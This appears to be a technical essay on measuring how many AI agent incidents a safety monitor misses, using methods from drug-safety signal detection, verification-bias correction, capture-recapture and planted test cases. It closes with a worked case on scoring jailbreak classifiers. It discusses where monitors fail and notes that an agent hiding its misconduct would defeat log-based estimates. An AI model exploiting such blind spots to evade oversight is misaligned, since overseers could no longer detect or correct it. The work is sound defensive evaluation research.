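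A pair missing from the label isn't necessarily harmless, because the FDA may not have recognised the side effect yet. The choice of controls can also favour one detector over another. Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023), in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, varied the criteria for choosing test cases and compared three algorithms that look for harmful drug combinations. Some criteria hardly affected the scores, while others raised one algorithm's score and lowered another's. They recommend using large test sets and stating the reason for every restriction.

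### Measuring lead time

Because each of the 62 side effects has a date, the same set can show how early an algorithm would have found them. Lead time is the interval between the algorithm's alert and a reference event, here the label change. Harpaz and colleagues ran the FDA's own algorithm on the reports available at the end of successive years. They measured its accuracy by AUC:

| Reports available up to | AUC |
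|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 0.70 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 |
| End of 2012 | 0.82 |
| September 2013 | 0.81 |

At least five years before the label changes, the algorithm ranked real side effects above controls 70% of the time. Testing it only on the 2013 data would have given 81%, partly because those data included reports that arrived after the FDA had announced the side effects.

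Testing on new side effects also changed which threshold looked best. An earlier study of medical literature, based on well-known side effects, had required three articles before raising an alert. On newer side effects, Harpaz and colleagues got an F1 of 0.65 with a threshold of one article, compared with 0.34 for three. Few articles exist about a problem that is just emerging, so a threshold chosen on well-known side effects can be much too strict.

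Lead time depends heavily on the reference date. Harpaz and colleagues warn that the FDA's internal investigations can begin up to two years before a label changes, so an alert a year before the change may have come a year after the FDA started looking. Label dates can also be hard to recover. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* compared alerts with drug labels from 1997 and 1998 and found that 5 of 14 alerts were not yet on the labels, but notes that there is little information on when events were added.

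For an AI incident, the evaluator should record when the misconduct began, when it caused harm, when someone first suspected a problem and when the company confirmed it. An incident counts as unknown when the detector was frozen only if nobody had suspected it by then. The confirmation date is too late to use for this, because engineers may have spent weeks discussing the case and adjusting the monitor before then.

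Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026) applied dated testing on a larger scale in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. For 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, they identified 2,337 pairs of a drug and a side effect added to its label between 2016 and 2019. An alert counted as a catch only if it came before the label change. Their new method also uses reports of medically similar events as evidence, so a few reports of mouth ulcers, for example, count for more if the drug also has reports of other mouth sores.

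| Method | Side effects caught before the label change | Alerts on real side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 50.1% | 16.1% |
| New method, standard threshold | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| New method, stricter threshold | 51.4% | 16.4% |

At the standard threshold, the new method caught 7 percentage points more of the side effects than the existing method, but it raised more false alarms. With a stricter threshold that made its precision about equal to the existing method's, the advantage shrank to 1.3 points. The new method was most useful for pairs with few reports. For pairs with three or fewer, it caught 26% of side effects, compared with 11% for the existing method, and its precision was slightly higher.

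The new method raised alerts an average of 1.75 quarters (more than five months) earlier than the existing method. Both methods caught 1,167 of the side effects, 817 of them in the same quarter. Only the new method caught another 165, and for these Haguinet and colleagues gave the existing method a detection date of early 2020, just after the study ended. The average therefore mixes catching side effects earlier with catching more of them. A company comparing two monitors should report recall separately from lead time, and calculate the difference in lead time only on incidents that both caught.

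Haguinet and colleagues used dates to keep later reports out of the algorithm's input, but they didn't freeze the method. They used all the available data to choose its settings. They tried the stricter threshold only after seeing the main results, and they say it needs independent validation. Restricting the input by date doesn't prevent researchers from choosing settings that suit the test.

### Rebuilding what the detector would have seen

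A live monitor reads whatever the logging system gives it, which may be cut short, badly formatted or missing the output of some tools. The evaluator should reproduce these conditions from the raw log by using the same length limit, dividing the transcript in the same way and leaving out anything that would have arrived later, including investigators' descriptions.

Even when everyone is trying to run a fair test, it can include information that wasn't available at the time. *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory* (Michael and Werner, 2018) describes a test of 14 models on the 2010 to 2012 earthquakes in New Zealand. Because the test was retrospective, the modellers could use detailed maps of how the faults had slipped, which are not routinely available in real time. The most accurate forecasts came from models that used the shape of the ruptured fault. Their scores show what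 is possible with good data, but a forecaster working during the earthquakes might not have had those data.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight language models as monitors that looked for mistakes in solutions to physics problems, with and without the correct final answer. Having the answer raised their average balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of sound solutions they passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. But almost all the improvement in recall came from solutions whose final answer was wrong, where the monitor could compare the two answers. There was no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Similarly, telling a monitor that a database was lost may help it explain the loss without helping it notice an agent that is about to cause one.

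Old logs often have gaps, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle incomplete logs before seeing the results. A company might freeze its monitor and collect 20 later incidents, six of which have incomplete logs. If the monitor flags all 14 incidents with complete logs and four of the other six, recall is 90% on all 20 and 100% without the incomplete ones. If live logs have similar gaps, 90% is the better estimate. If the company has since repaired its logging, it could reasonably report the 100% as well, provided it says how many incidents it left out.

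### Deciding what counts as a hit

The monitor flagged 18 of those 20 incidents at some point in the transcript. Stricter definitions of a hit give much lower scores:

| What counts as a hit | Incidents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the transcript anywhere | 18 | 90% |
| It raises the flag before the harm | 12 | 60% |
| It does so for the right reason | 9 | 45% |
| A person also sees that flag in time to act | 6 | 30% |

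The definition of a hit should depend on what the company uses the monitor for. If investigators only want to find incidents afterwards, a flag anywhere in the transcript is enough. If the monitor is supposed to prevent harm, the flag has to come early enough for a person or software to respond. When an on-call engineer needs ten minutes to stop an agent, a flag thirty seconds before a deletion is a miss, but it would count as a hit if software paused the agent automatically.

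A monitor can also easily meet the "flagged anywhere" criterion by chance. Suppose it reads a long transcript in 200 pieces and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging the transcript at least once, even if it can't recognise misconduct at all. Evaluators should therefore count flags in the same unit for incidents and harmless sessions. Reporting recall per transcript but false positives per piece would make this useless monitor look excellent, with 87% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

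Checking the reason for a flag helps separate detection from luck. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitors that weren't given the correct answer flagged 62% of the faulty solutions on average, but identified the first mistake in only 26%. Some of that gap reflects ambiguity about where the first mistake is. When a group of physicists and a pair of debating AI models each named a first mistake in the same solution, they chose the same step only about half the time. For incidents, the evaluator could write down one or more acceptable reasons before running the monitor, then ask a reviewer who doesn't know which monitor produced an explanation to judge whether it matches one of them. A flag for the wrong reason may still lead a person to the incident, but it is poor evidence that the monitor will catch the next incident of that kind.

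If the evaluator puts off defining an incident, a single ambiguous case can decide the outcome. Michael and Werner describe a 30-year forecast for California's San Andreas fault, published in 1988 without an agreed method for testing it. When the seismologist David Jackson assessed it three decades later, only one earthquake clearly matched the forecast. Another, the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, may or may not have been on the fault. The forecast passed a test of the number of earthquakes only if Loma Prieta counted. CSEP avoids such arguments by using observations from sources agreed in advance, which neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret. A company could similarly have people outside the monitor's team decide which events are incidents.

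Whether a flag reaches a person also depends on how many other flags that person receives. Norén, Donegan and colleagues describe a pilot study in which reviewers examined about 500 statistical alerts from British primary care records and dismissed more than 400 at an early stage. Among the rest, they found some cases of delayed diagnosis and inappropriate prescribing, but no new side effects.

### Running the same threshold on ordinary traffic

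A detector that flags everything would pass every test described so far with 100% recall, except those that check its reasons or require a person to see the flag. To rule this out, the evaluator has to run the frozen detector, with the same threshold, on sessions where nothing is known to have gone wrong.

The developer who registered a detector in August 2026 had earlier built a monitor that blocked 50.0% of harmful agent sessions, but also 48.8% of comparable harmless ones. Many of its flags came from rules about actions that agents also need for legitimate work, such as using administrator rights. In matched pairs of sessions, one such rule fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones. When the developer downgraded these rules, the false positive rate fell to 4.7%, but recall also fell, to 9.1%.

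These rates imply that the original monitor was almost no help in deciding what to read. In a million sessions with 100 incidents, it would flag 50 incidents and about 488,000 harmless sessions. A reviewer would find one incident in every 9,760 flagged sessions, compared with one in 10,000 when picking sessions at random. (The real figure might be better, since the harmless sessions in the test resembled the harmful ones more closely than ordinary traffic does.)

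A good test includes matched sessions, to show whether the detector can distinguish an incident from legitimate work of the same kind, and a random sample of ordinary traffic, to show how many false alarms the company will have to deal with. A detector might wrongly flag 30% of harmless database migrations and still have a low overall false alarm rate, because migrations are rare.

Even a much better monitor can produce more flags than its reviewers can read. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch 90 of the 100 incidents and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

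Precision on a balanced test set does not show this. With the same rates on a set like that of Harpaz and colleagues, which has 62 positives and 75 negatives, nearly 99% of the monitor's flags would be correct, compared with 0.9% on the million sessions. The difference arises because incidents make up 45% of the test set but only 0.01% of the traffic.

It is therefore better to start from an alarm budget, which is the number of flags that people can actually read. With a budget of B flags, the highest affordable false positive rate is:

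(B − incidents the monitor catches) ÷ harmless sessions

If reviewers can read 1,000 flags per million sessions and the monitor catches 70 incidents, the false positive rate can't exceed about 0.093%. The evaluator sets the threshold to stay within that limit, using traffic from before the freeze, and then measures recall on the later incidents. Lowering recall in this way can increase the number of incidents people find:

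| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags raised | Incidents found in 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | about 10,090 | about 9 |
| High | 70% | 0.09% | about 970 | 70 |

The table assumes that reviewers pick flags at random when there are too many to read. They would do much better by reading the highest-scoring flags first, but this amounts to using the high threshold. The company should then report a recall of 70%, because reviewers would never reach the other 20 incidents that the monitor flagged.

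Estimating such low false positive rates takes a fairly large sample. If a monitor raises no flags in 3,000 ordinary sessions, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms per million sessions and use up the whole budget. With 30,000 sessions and no flags, the upper limit falls to 0.01%. The extra sessions take computing time but little human effort, since people only have to read the flagged ones, to separate false alarms from unrecorded incidents. Any incidents they find this way stay out of the recall calculation, because the monitor itself flagged them.

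The sample of ordinary traffic should come from the same period as the incidents. If the company compared incidents from 2026 with harmless sessions from 2024, a monitor could partly separate them by recognising newer tools. The evaluator should also repeat the measurement after a product launch or a change in what agents are allowed to do, because the same threshold can then produce many more flags.

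### What later incidents can't reveal

Freezing the detector prevents the team from fitting it to the test, but new incidents still have to pass the same filters as the old ones to enter the record. The drug-safety sets have the same limitation, since they include only side effects that the FDA eventually recognised.

Seismologists are in a better position because instruments record earthquakes whether or not anyone feels them. Even so, Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that earthquake catalogues miss small events early in aftershock sequences and where detection is poor. They say CSEP still needs models of the difference between the catalogues and what actually happened.

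Suppose the company in the earlier example of obvious and subtle incidents freezes its monitor and waits another year. It can again expect to record about 30 obvious incidents and one subtle one, so the monitor will still score about 93% even though its true recall is 57.5%. The company might take the second score as confirmation of the first, but both records are missing the same kind of incident.

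## Estimating how many incidents were missed

To correct the misleading 93%, the company needs evidence about incidents nobody recorded. It can read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, compare the results of independent searches, or plant artificial incidents and count how many the monitor catches.

### Reading transcripts the monitor did not flag

Doctors have a similar problem with cancer screening. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but doctors mostly do biopsies on patients whose screening test was abnormal. They rarely find out about the cancers the test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias.

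Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give a made-up example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers that biopsies found, or 91%. But doctors did biopsies on only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so each of the five cancers in that group probably stands for ten. The Begg–Greenes correction, named after the researchers who published it in 1983, scales up both rows:

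corrected recall = F × p ÷ (F × p + U × m)

Here F is the number of flagged cases, and p is the share of those checked that are real. U is the number of unflagged cases, and m is the share of those checked that are real. The formula gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the rest, so corrected recall is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that the unflagged cases someone checked are typical of all the unflagged cases. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends checking a random share of them. In the prostate cancer study it analysed, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy. The correction uses his result to estimate the results of the other 220. He was not typical of them, because he had the biopsy only after a computer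 program found something suspicious on his scan.

Even with a random sample, the corrected figure is unstable when reviewers find few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, these are the results for different numbers of cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans who had a biopsy:

| Missed cancers found | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
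| 0 | 100% |

Published results can be just as fragile. Cronin and Vickers recalculated a study of a cervical cancer test by Dannecker and colleagues, who reported 100% recall after the correction. If one woman with a negative test had turned out to have the disease, recall would have been 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans by Miller and colleagues found 32 misses and reported 65% recall. With 25 or 40 misses, recall would have changed only to 68% or 62%.

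The usual ways of calculating a margin of error don't solve the problem. If the data contain no misses, every bootstrap sample gives a recall of 100%, as it would with the five campaigns discussed earlier.

### How many clean reviews it takes

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and confirm 400 incidents. They also read 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no incidents, so the Begg–Greenes formula gives a recall of 100%.

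A detector may have missed incidents even if a review of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts finds none. When a random sample of n cases contains no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the share of incidents is about 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 transcripts that is 0.1%, so about 1,000 incidents could remain among one million unflagged transcripts. If the detector caught 400 incidents, the review shows only that recall is at least 400 ÷ 1,400, or about 29%.

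Finding even one incident would change the estimate dramatically:

| Incidents found in 3,000 unflagged transcripts | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 1 | 333 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 666 | 38% | 16% |
| 5 | 1,665 | 19% | 10% |

The lower limit is much more stable than the estimate, so it is the better figure to report.

To show that recall is at least R, the company needs roughly this many reviews without finding an incident:

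3 × U × R ÷ (C × (1 − R))

C is the number of incidents the monitor has caught. In this example, reviewers would have to read about 7,500 transcripts without finding a missed incident to show that recall is at least 50%, about 30,000 to show 80%, and about 67,000 to show 90%. At ten minutes per transcript, 67,000 reviews would take one person more than six years. If those reviews turned up one missed incident, the lower limit on recall would fall from 90% to about 85%.

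Estimating the number of misses precisely is harder still. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculate how many posts a platform has to label to estimate the frequency of rule-breaking posts to within 20%. It takes about 9,500 if one post in 100 breaks the rules, and about 96,000 if one in 1,000 does. In our example, a monitor with 90% recall would have missed only about 44 incidents. To estimate that number to within 20%, reviewers would have to read about two-thirds of the unflagged transcripts.

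An example from Wei and colleagues shows why the effort can be worthwhile. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't specify how to measure it. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, mainly because most were harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A platform that reported only the first figure would hide how many toxic comments its filter had missed.

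### Reading more transcripts where scores are higher

A monitor's misses are often more common just below its threshold than among transcripts with very low scores. Reviewers can use this to find more incidents with the same number of reviews. They divide the unflagged transcripts into bands by score, read a larger share of the higher bands, and scale up each result by the size of its band:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (transcripts in the band × share of reviewed transcripts that are incidents)

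Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average because people judge every sampled transcript and each band counts in proportion to its share of the traffic.

Wei and colleagues sorted the comments that had passed their filter into bands of equal size, using scores from a separate classifier. They sampled a few comments from each band to see where the results varied most, then took most of the remaining sample from those bands. This needed up to half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On six Reddit forums, it saved between 15% and 42%. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* found a similar benefit for a classifier that picks out paragraphs about wages. Its developers sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. <br>

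The recall estimates in that 2025 paper had a spread of 0.034 with random samples and 0.014 with samples from the bands.

Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest is more likely to sample items with more views and higher risk scores, and it weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. Across three policy areas, using risk scores multiplied the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by 6 to 11.

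Relying too heavily on the risk scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making selection proportional to the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was with proportional selection, because a few unlikely selections had enormous weights.

Suppose the monitor's 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain 40 incidents. A random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged transcripts has only about a one-in-nine chance of including any of them. If reviewers instead read 2,000 of the high-scoring transcripts and 1,000 of the other 979,000, both chosen at random, they can expect to find four of the 40. Since they read a tenth of the high-scoring transcripts, multiplying four by ten gives the correct estimate for that group.

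If they find nothing in the lower band, they would estimate recall at 400 ÷ 440, or 91%. But after 1,000 reviews with no incidents found, there could still be about 2,900 incidents among the 979,000 low-scoring transcripts. The lower bound on recall is therefore only about 12%, compared with 29% when reviewers read 3,000 transcripts at random and found nothing. Reading mainly high-scoring transcripts reduces the work of counting near misses, but it provides less evidence about incidents that the monitor scores low.

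The company can reduce this risk by reserving a fixed number of reviews for the lowest band. It can also base the bands on something other than the monitor's score, such as another model's score or the agent's permissions. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses bands to protect against badly calibrated scores and weighted selection within each band to find more errors.

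### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes mistake harmless transcripts for incidents, which matters a lot when incidents are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the items they flag will be harmless. In the monitor example, the same error rate would produce three false alarms in 3,000 reviews. Scaling these up would give an estimate of 1,000 missed incidents and 29% recall, even if the monitor had missed nothing.

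If the company knows the reviewers' error rates, it can use the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the reviewers' false positive rate and r is their recall. Suppose they report six incidents in 3,000 transcripts (0.2%), f is 0.1% and r is 80%. The corrected share is about 0.125%, which gives an estimate of 1,250 missed incidents instead of 2,000. Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of transcripts known to be harmless. Having a second person check every reported incident is usually easier, since there are so few.

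Incidents that reviewers overlook are harder to deal with because there is nothing to recheck. In the Swedish comparison of two hospital review teams, one team found only 62% of the harmful events that the two found together. If transcript reviewers also catch 62% of incidents, the detector could still have missed up to about 1,600 incidents after 3,000 clean reviews, and guaranteed recall falls from 29% to 20%. Showing a recall of 90% would then take nearly 110,000 clean reviews.

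Language models make reviews on this scale affordable. Pinterest uses them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, and Dobi and colleagues say this costs about 95% less than human review. People check a random subsample, drawn the same way as the main sample, to measure the model's error rates.

A model that reviews a monitor's misses needs especially careful checks. If it is similar to the monitor, it may overlook the same incidents, and its recall on those incidents could be close to zero even if its recall on ordinary test cases is high. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that errors in the reference standard can make a test look better or worse, depending on whether the test and the standard tend to be wrong about the same patients.

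They also warn that people search harder for disease when they know a test was positive. Reviewers who can see the flags may likewise read flagged transcripts carefully and skim the rest, which would hide the monitor's misses. The company can prevent this by removing the scores and mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts in one queue.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If they marked 80 fish and 80% of the second catch is marked, the lake probably contains about 100 fish.

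Suppose a monitor finds 80 incidents, staff find 50, and 40 of these are the same. The estimate is:

total = monitor's finds × staff's finds ÷ overlap = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

Together the two searches found 90 different incidents, so about ten remain unknown. The monitor's estimated recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

That 80% is simply the monitor's recorded recall on the staff record, since it found 40 of the staff's 50 incidents. This is always true, whatever the numbers:

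monitor's finds ÷ (monitor's finds × staff's finds ÷ overlap) = overlap ÷ staff's finds

Capture-recapture can't correct a misleading recorded recall, because it is accurate only if the monitor catches the same share of the incidents staff notice as of those they miss. This is the zero-covariance condition from earlier.

In the earlier example with 50 obvious and 50 subtle incidents, the monitor found 57.5 on average, staff found 31, and 28.7 were found by both. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 62. The two searches had already found about 60 different incidents, so the company would conclude that only two were missing, when the real number is 40.

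According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the estimated total is too low if a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and too high if it is less likely. For monitors, the estimate is probably more often too low, because both staff and monitors tend to find obvious incidents.

Separating incidents by type can help. For the obvious incidents, the same formula gives the correct total of 50. With enough data, it would also be right on average for the subtle ones. But staff recorded only one subtle incident, so the overlap will usually be zero and the formula will give no estimate.

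In real tests, two detectors can agree completely on some types of flaw and not at all on others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, compares language models with Snyk's own code scanner at finding flaws in JavaScript programs. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws in the reference set but none of the cross-site request forgery flaws. The scanner scored 100% on everything because its own findings made up the reference set. A single overlap figure for all flaws would hide the difference between types.

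### Matching, referrals and margins of error

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for a two-source estimate:

- The study clearly defines which cases belong to the population.
- Researchers can reliably match cases between the sources.
- Neither source depends on the other.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing in each source.

Matching can be difficult when a staff report describes "the database problem on Tuesday" and the monitor's alert contains only a transcript number. Missing a true match makes the estimated total too high, while matching two different incidents makes it too low.

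Sources also stop being independent when one passes cases to the other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. Suppose 15 of the 40 shared incidents are in the staff record only because the monitor alerted staff to them. Without the alerts, staff would have found 35 incidents, 25 of which the monitor also found. The estimated total rises from 100 to 112, and the monitor's recall falls from 80% to 71%.

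When numbers are small, epidemiologists often use a slightly different formula by Chapman, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives with a 95% margin of error. For the original numbers, the formula gives a total of about 100, with a range of 90 to 109. The monitor's recall would then be between 73% and 89%. This range accounts only for chance, so if the sources are related, even a narrow range can exclude the true value.

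### What a third source adds

A third source can show whether the first two are related. Suppose customers independently report 20 incidents. Staff had noticed ten of these, and the monitor flagged nine of them. It flagged only four of the ten that staff had not noticed, so both had missed the other six. At least among incidents that customers report, the monitor does better on those that staff notice.

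These are the counts from all three sources:

| Found by | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Monitor, staff and customers | 9 |
| Monitor and staff | 31 |
| Monitor and customers | 4 |
| Staff and customers | 1 |
| Monitor only | 36 |
| Staff only | 9 |
| Customers only | 6 |
| Nobody | Unknown |

To estimate the last row, the company still has to assume something about incidents that nobody found. Each of the following assumptions fits the seven known counts perfectly:

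| Assumption | Found by nobody | Total | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and staff are independent among incidents that customers didn't report | 10 | 106 | 75% |
| Monitor and customers are independent among incidents that staff didn't notice | 54 | 150 | 53% |
| Any two sources may be related, but equally strongly whether or not the third found the incident | 141 | 237 | 34% |

The last estimate also depends heavily on the one incident that only staff and customers found. If there had been two such incidents, the estimated number of unknown incidents would have roughly halved.

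Larger samples don't remove the problem. Jones and colleagues used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England had problem drug use. The records covered 192,551 people. Four models fitted the data perfectly, and their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard method would have selected the model that gave 927,000, which experts considered impossibly high. Adding prison records as a fourth source raised the standard method's estimate to 1.6 million.

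*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that every such estimate needs an assumption the data can't test, and that researchers should not produce an estimate if they can't justify that assumption.

### Using a random audit as the second search

The company can make two sources independent by making one of them a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) calls the random sample an anchor stream. In its example, a community offers voluntary disease tests, then tests a random sample of residents once voluntary testing has closed. The random selection can't depend on who volunteered, and it happens too late to influence who volunteers.

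For the monitor, the company would wait until the monitor and staff had finished, then draw transcripts at random. If it reads a share s of all transcripts, the estimated total is:

total = incidents already known + new incidents found in the audit ÷ s

This is essentially the random review described earlier, but it also uses incidents that staff found. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that even a small random sample, combined with existing records, can give a much more precise estimate than the usual capture-recapture formula. But the audit still has to find some incidents. If they occur in only one in 20,000 transcripts, an audit of 3,000 will usually find none.

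### Actions missing from every log

Neither reviewers nor monitors can find an incident that left no trace in the transcripts. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried to count missing actions by applying capture-recapture to three incomplete logs of the same AI agents: the agents' own activity records, the access logs of the servers they used, and the final state of the environment. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that carried the first two kinds of log, so that some records were lost.

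The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those runs count as failures, the success rate is just under the 90% target. Without the record of the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

Earlier simulations showed that the method can easily fail without warning. Its ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time when records disappeared independently. When Theodoro made losses a fifth more common for actions that left no trace in the final state, this success rate fell to 19%, although the ranges were hardly any wider. In one set of tasks, matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%.

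These experiments counted all actions, not just harmful ones. An agent that hides its misconduct would cause the kind of loss that makes the method fail, because its harmful actions would be the most likely to go missing. Theodoro concludes that a company has to check the method's conditions by reviewing how its logging works, since a problem won't show up in the estimate.

### Planting artificial incidents

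With planted cases, the company knows how many incidents there are because it created them. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on them is 90%. If it has also caught 400 real incidents, the estimated total is:

real incidents = real incidents caught ÷ recall on planted cases = 400 ÷ 0.9 = 444

This assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones. The monitor in the earlier example had a true recall of 57.5%. If the company plants 40 obvious cases and ten subtle ones, the monitor will catch, on average, 38 of the obvious ones and two of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. Reporting the two types separately would at least show that the monitor is poor at catching subtle cases, even if nobody knows how common they are.

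Medical researchers make a similar mistake when they evaluate a diagnostic test on clear cases of a disease and very healthy volunteers. Pavlou and colleagues call these groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 diagnostic test studies, in which studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited them together.

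Recall can also depend on how many cases are placed together. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing different numbers of security flaws. In C programs, one model found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. A company that puts many planted incidents into one transcript to save time may therefore measure a different recall than if it had spread them out.

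The company can check whether planted cases resemble recorded incidents by mixing the two and asking reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers can't, that is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the planted cases resemble incidents nobody has recorded. It also helps if the case writers haven't seen the monitor's prompt, since they might otherwise build cases around what the monitor is meant to detect.

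Planted cases can also test reviewers. By adding some to the review queue, the company can estimate the reviewers' recall, which it needs to interpret a clean audit. It can also check whether an alert reaches the right person in time, which is useful even if the planted cases are fairly easy.

Evaluations should report results on planted cases separately from results on real ones. *Introducing Aardvark*, OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of an AI agent that searches code for security flaws, gives only a combined figure. OpenAI reports that Aardvark (since renamed Codex Security) found 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test repositories. It presents this as evidence of high recall and real-world effectiveness, but doesn't give the number of flaws or the share that were planted.

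If half the flaws were planted, Aardvark could have scored 92% by finding all of the planted ones and 84% of the known ones, or the reverse. If only 8% were known, it could have missed all of them and still scored 92%. The announcement also says that Aardvark found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, ten of which received official identifiers. This shows that it can find flaws outside the record, but not what share of them it finds.

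### Choosing a method

The methods work best together. Planted cases can measure how many incidents the reviewers overlook. A random audit can then estimate an upper limit on how many the monitor missed, and other searches can find incidents that the audit was too small to catch.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of unflagged transcripts | High: about 67,000 clean reviews to show 90% recall in the example | Reviewers recognise incidents, or the company knows how often they don't | A lower limit on recall across all the stored transcripts |
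| Review weighted towards higher scores | Lower for the same number of finds | The same, with enough reviews of low-scoring transcripts | How many incidents fall just below the threshold, but little about those with very low scores |
| Capture-recapture | Low if the searches already exist, apart from matching their finds | The searches are independent, or related in a way the company can justify | An estimated total, which is usually too low if the searches favour the same incidents |
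| Planted cases | Moderate: people have to design realistic cases | Planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones | Recall on each type of planted case, and whether reviewers and alerts work |

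## Worked case: a safety classifier scored on jailbreak logs

Many companies that run chatbots use a classifier to screen conversations for jailbreaks, and they can test a new classifier on the jailbreaks in their logs. A jailbreak typically combines a harmful request with wording meant to get it past the model's safeguards. Many attempts fail, so an evaluator has to decide whether recall means the share of all attempts that the classifier flags or the share of successful ones that it flags.

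### Attempts and successes

A detector's recall on all jailbreak attempts can differ a lot from its recall on the ones that succeed. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that recognises jailbreaks by their effect on the chatbot. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 81.5% of attempts but 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. A company needs the second figure if it wants to prevent harm, and the first if it wants to find people who keep trying.

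When safeguards are strong, almost every attempt in a jailbreak log fails. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic offered bounties for attacks on its classifiers. About 198,000 attempts on the newest system turned up one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The newer system's rate is about a quarter of the older one's, but if the two were equally strong, a gap at least this favourable to the newer one would still appear about one time in seven. With so few successes, even 198,000 attempts are weak evidence about which system is harder to break.

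The number of successes also depends on the judge. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts a chatbot's answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successful jailbreaks. A judge that checks only whether the chatbot refused would count all but the refusals as successes.

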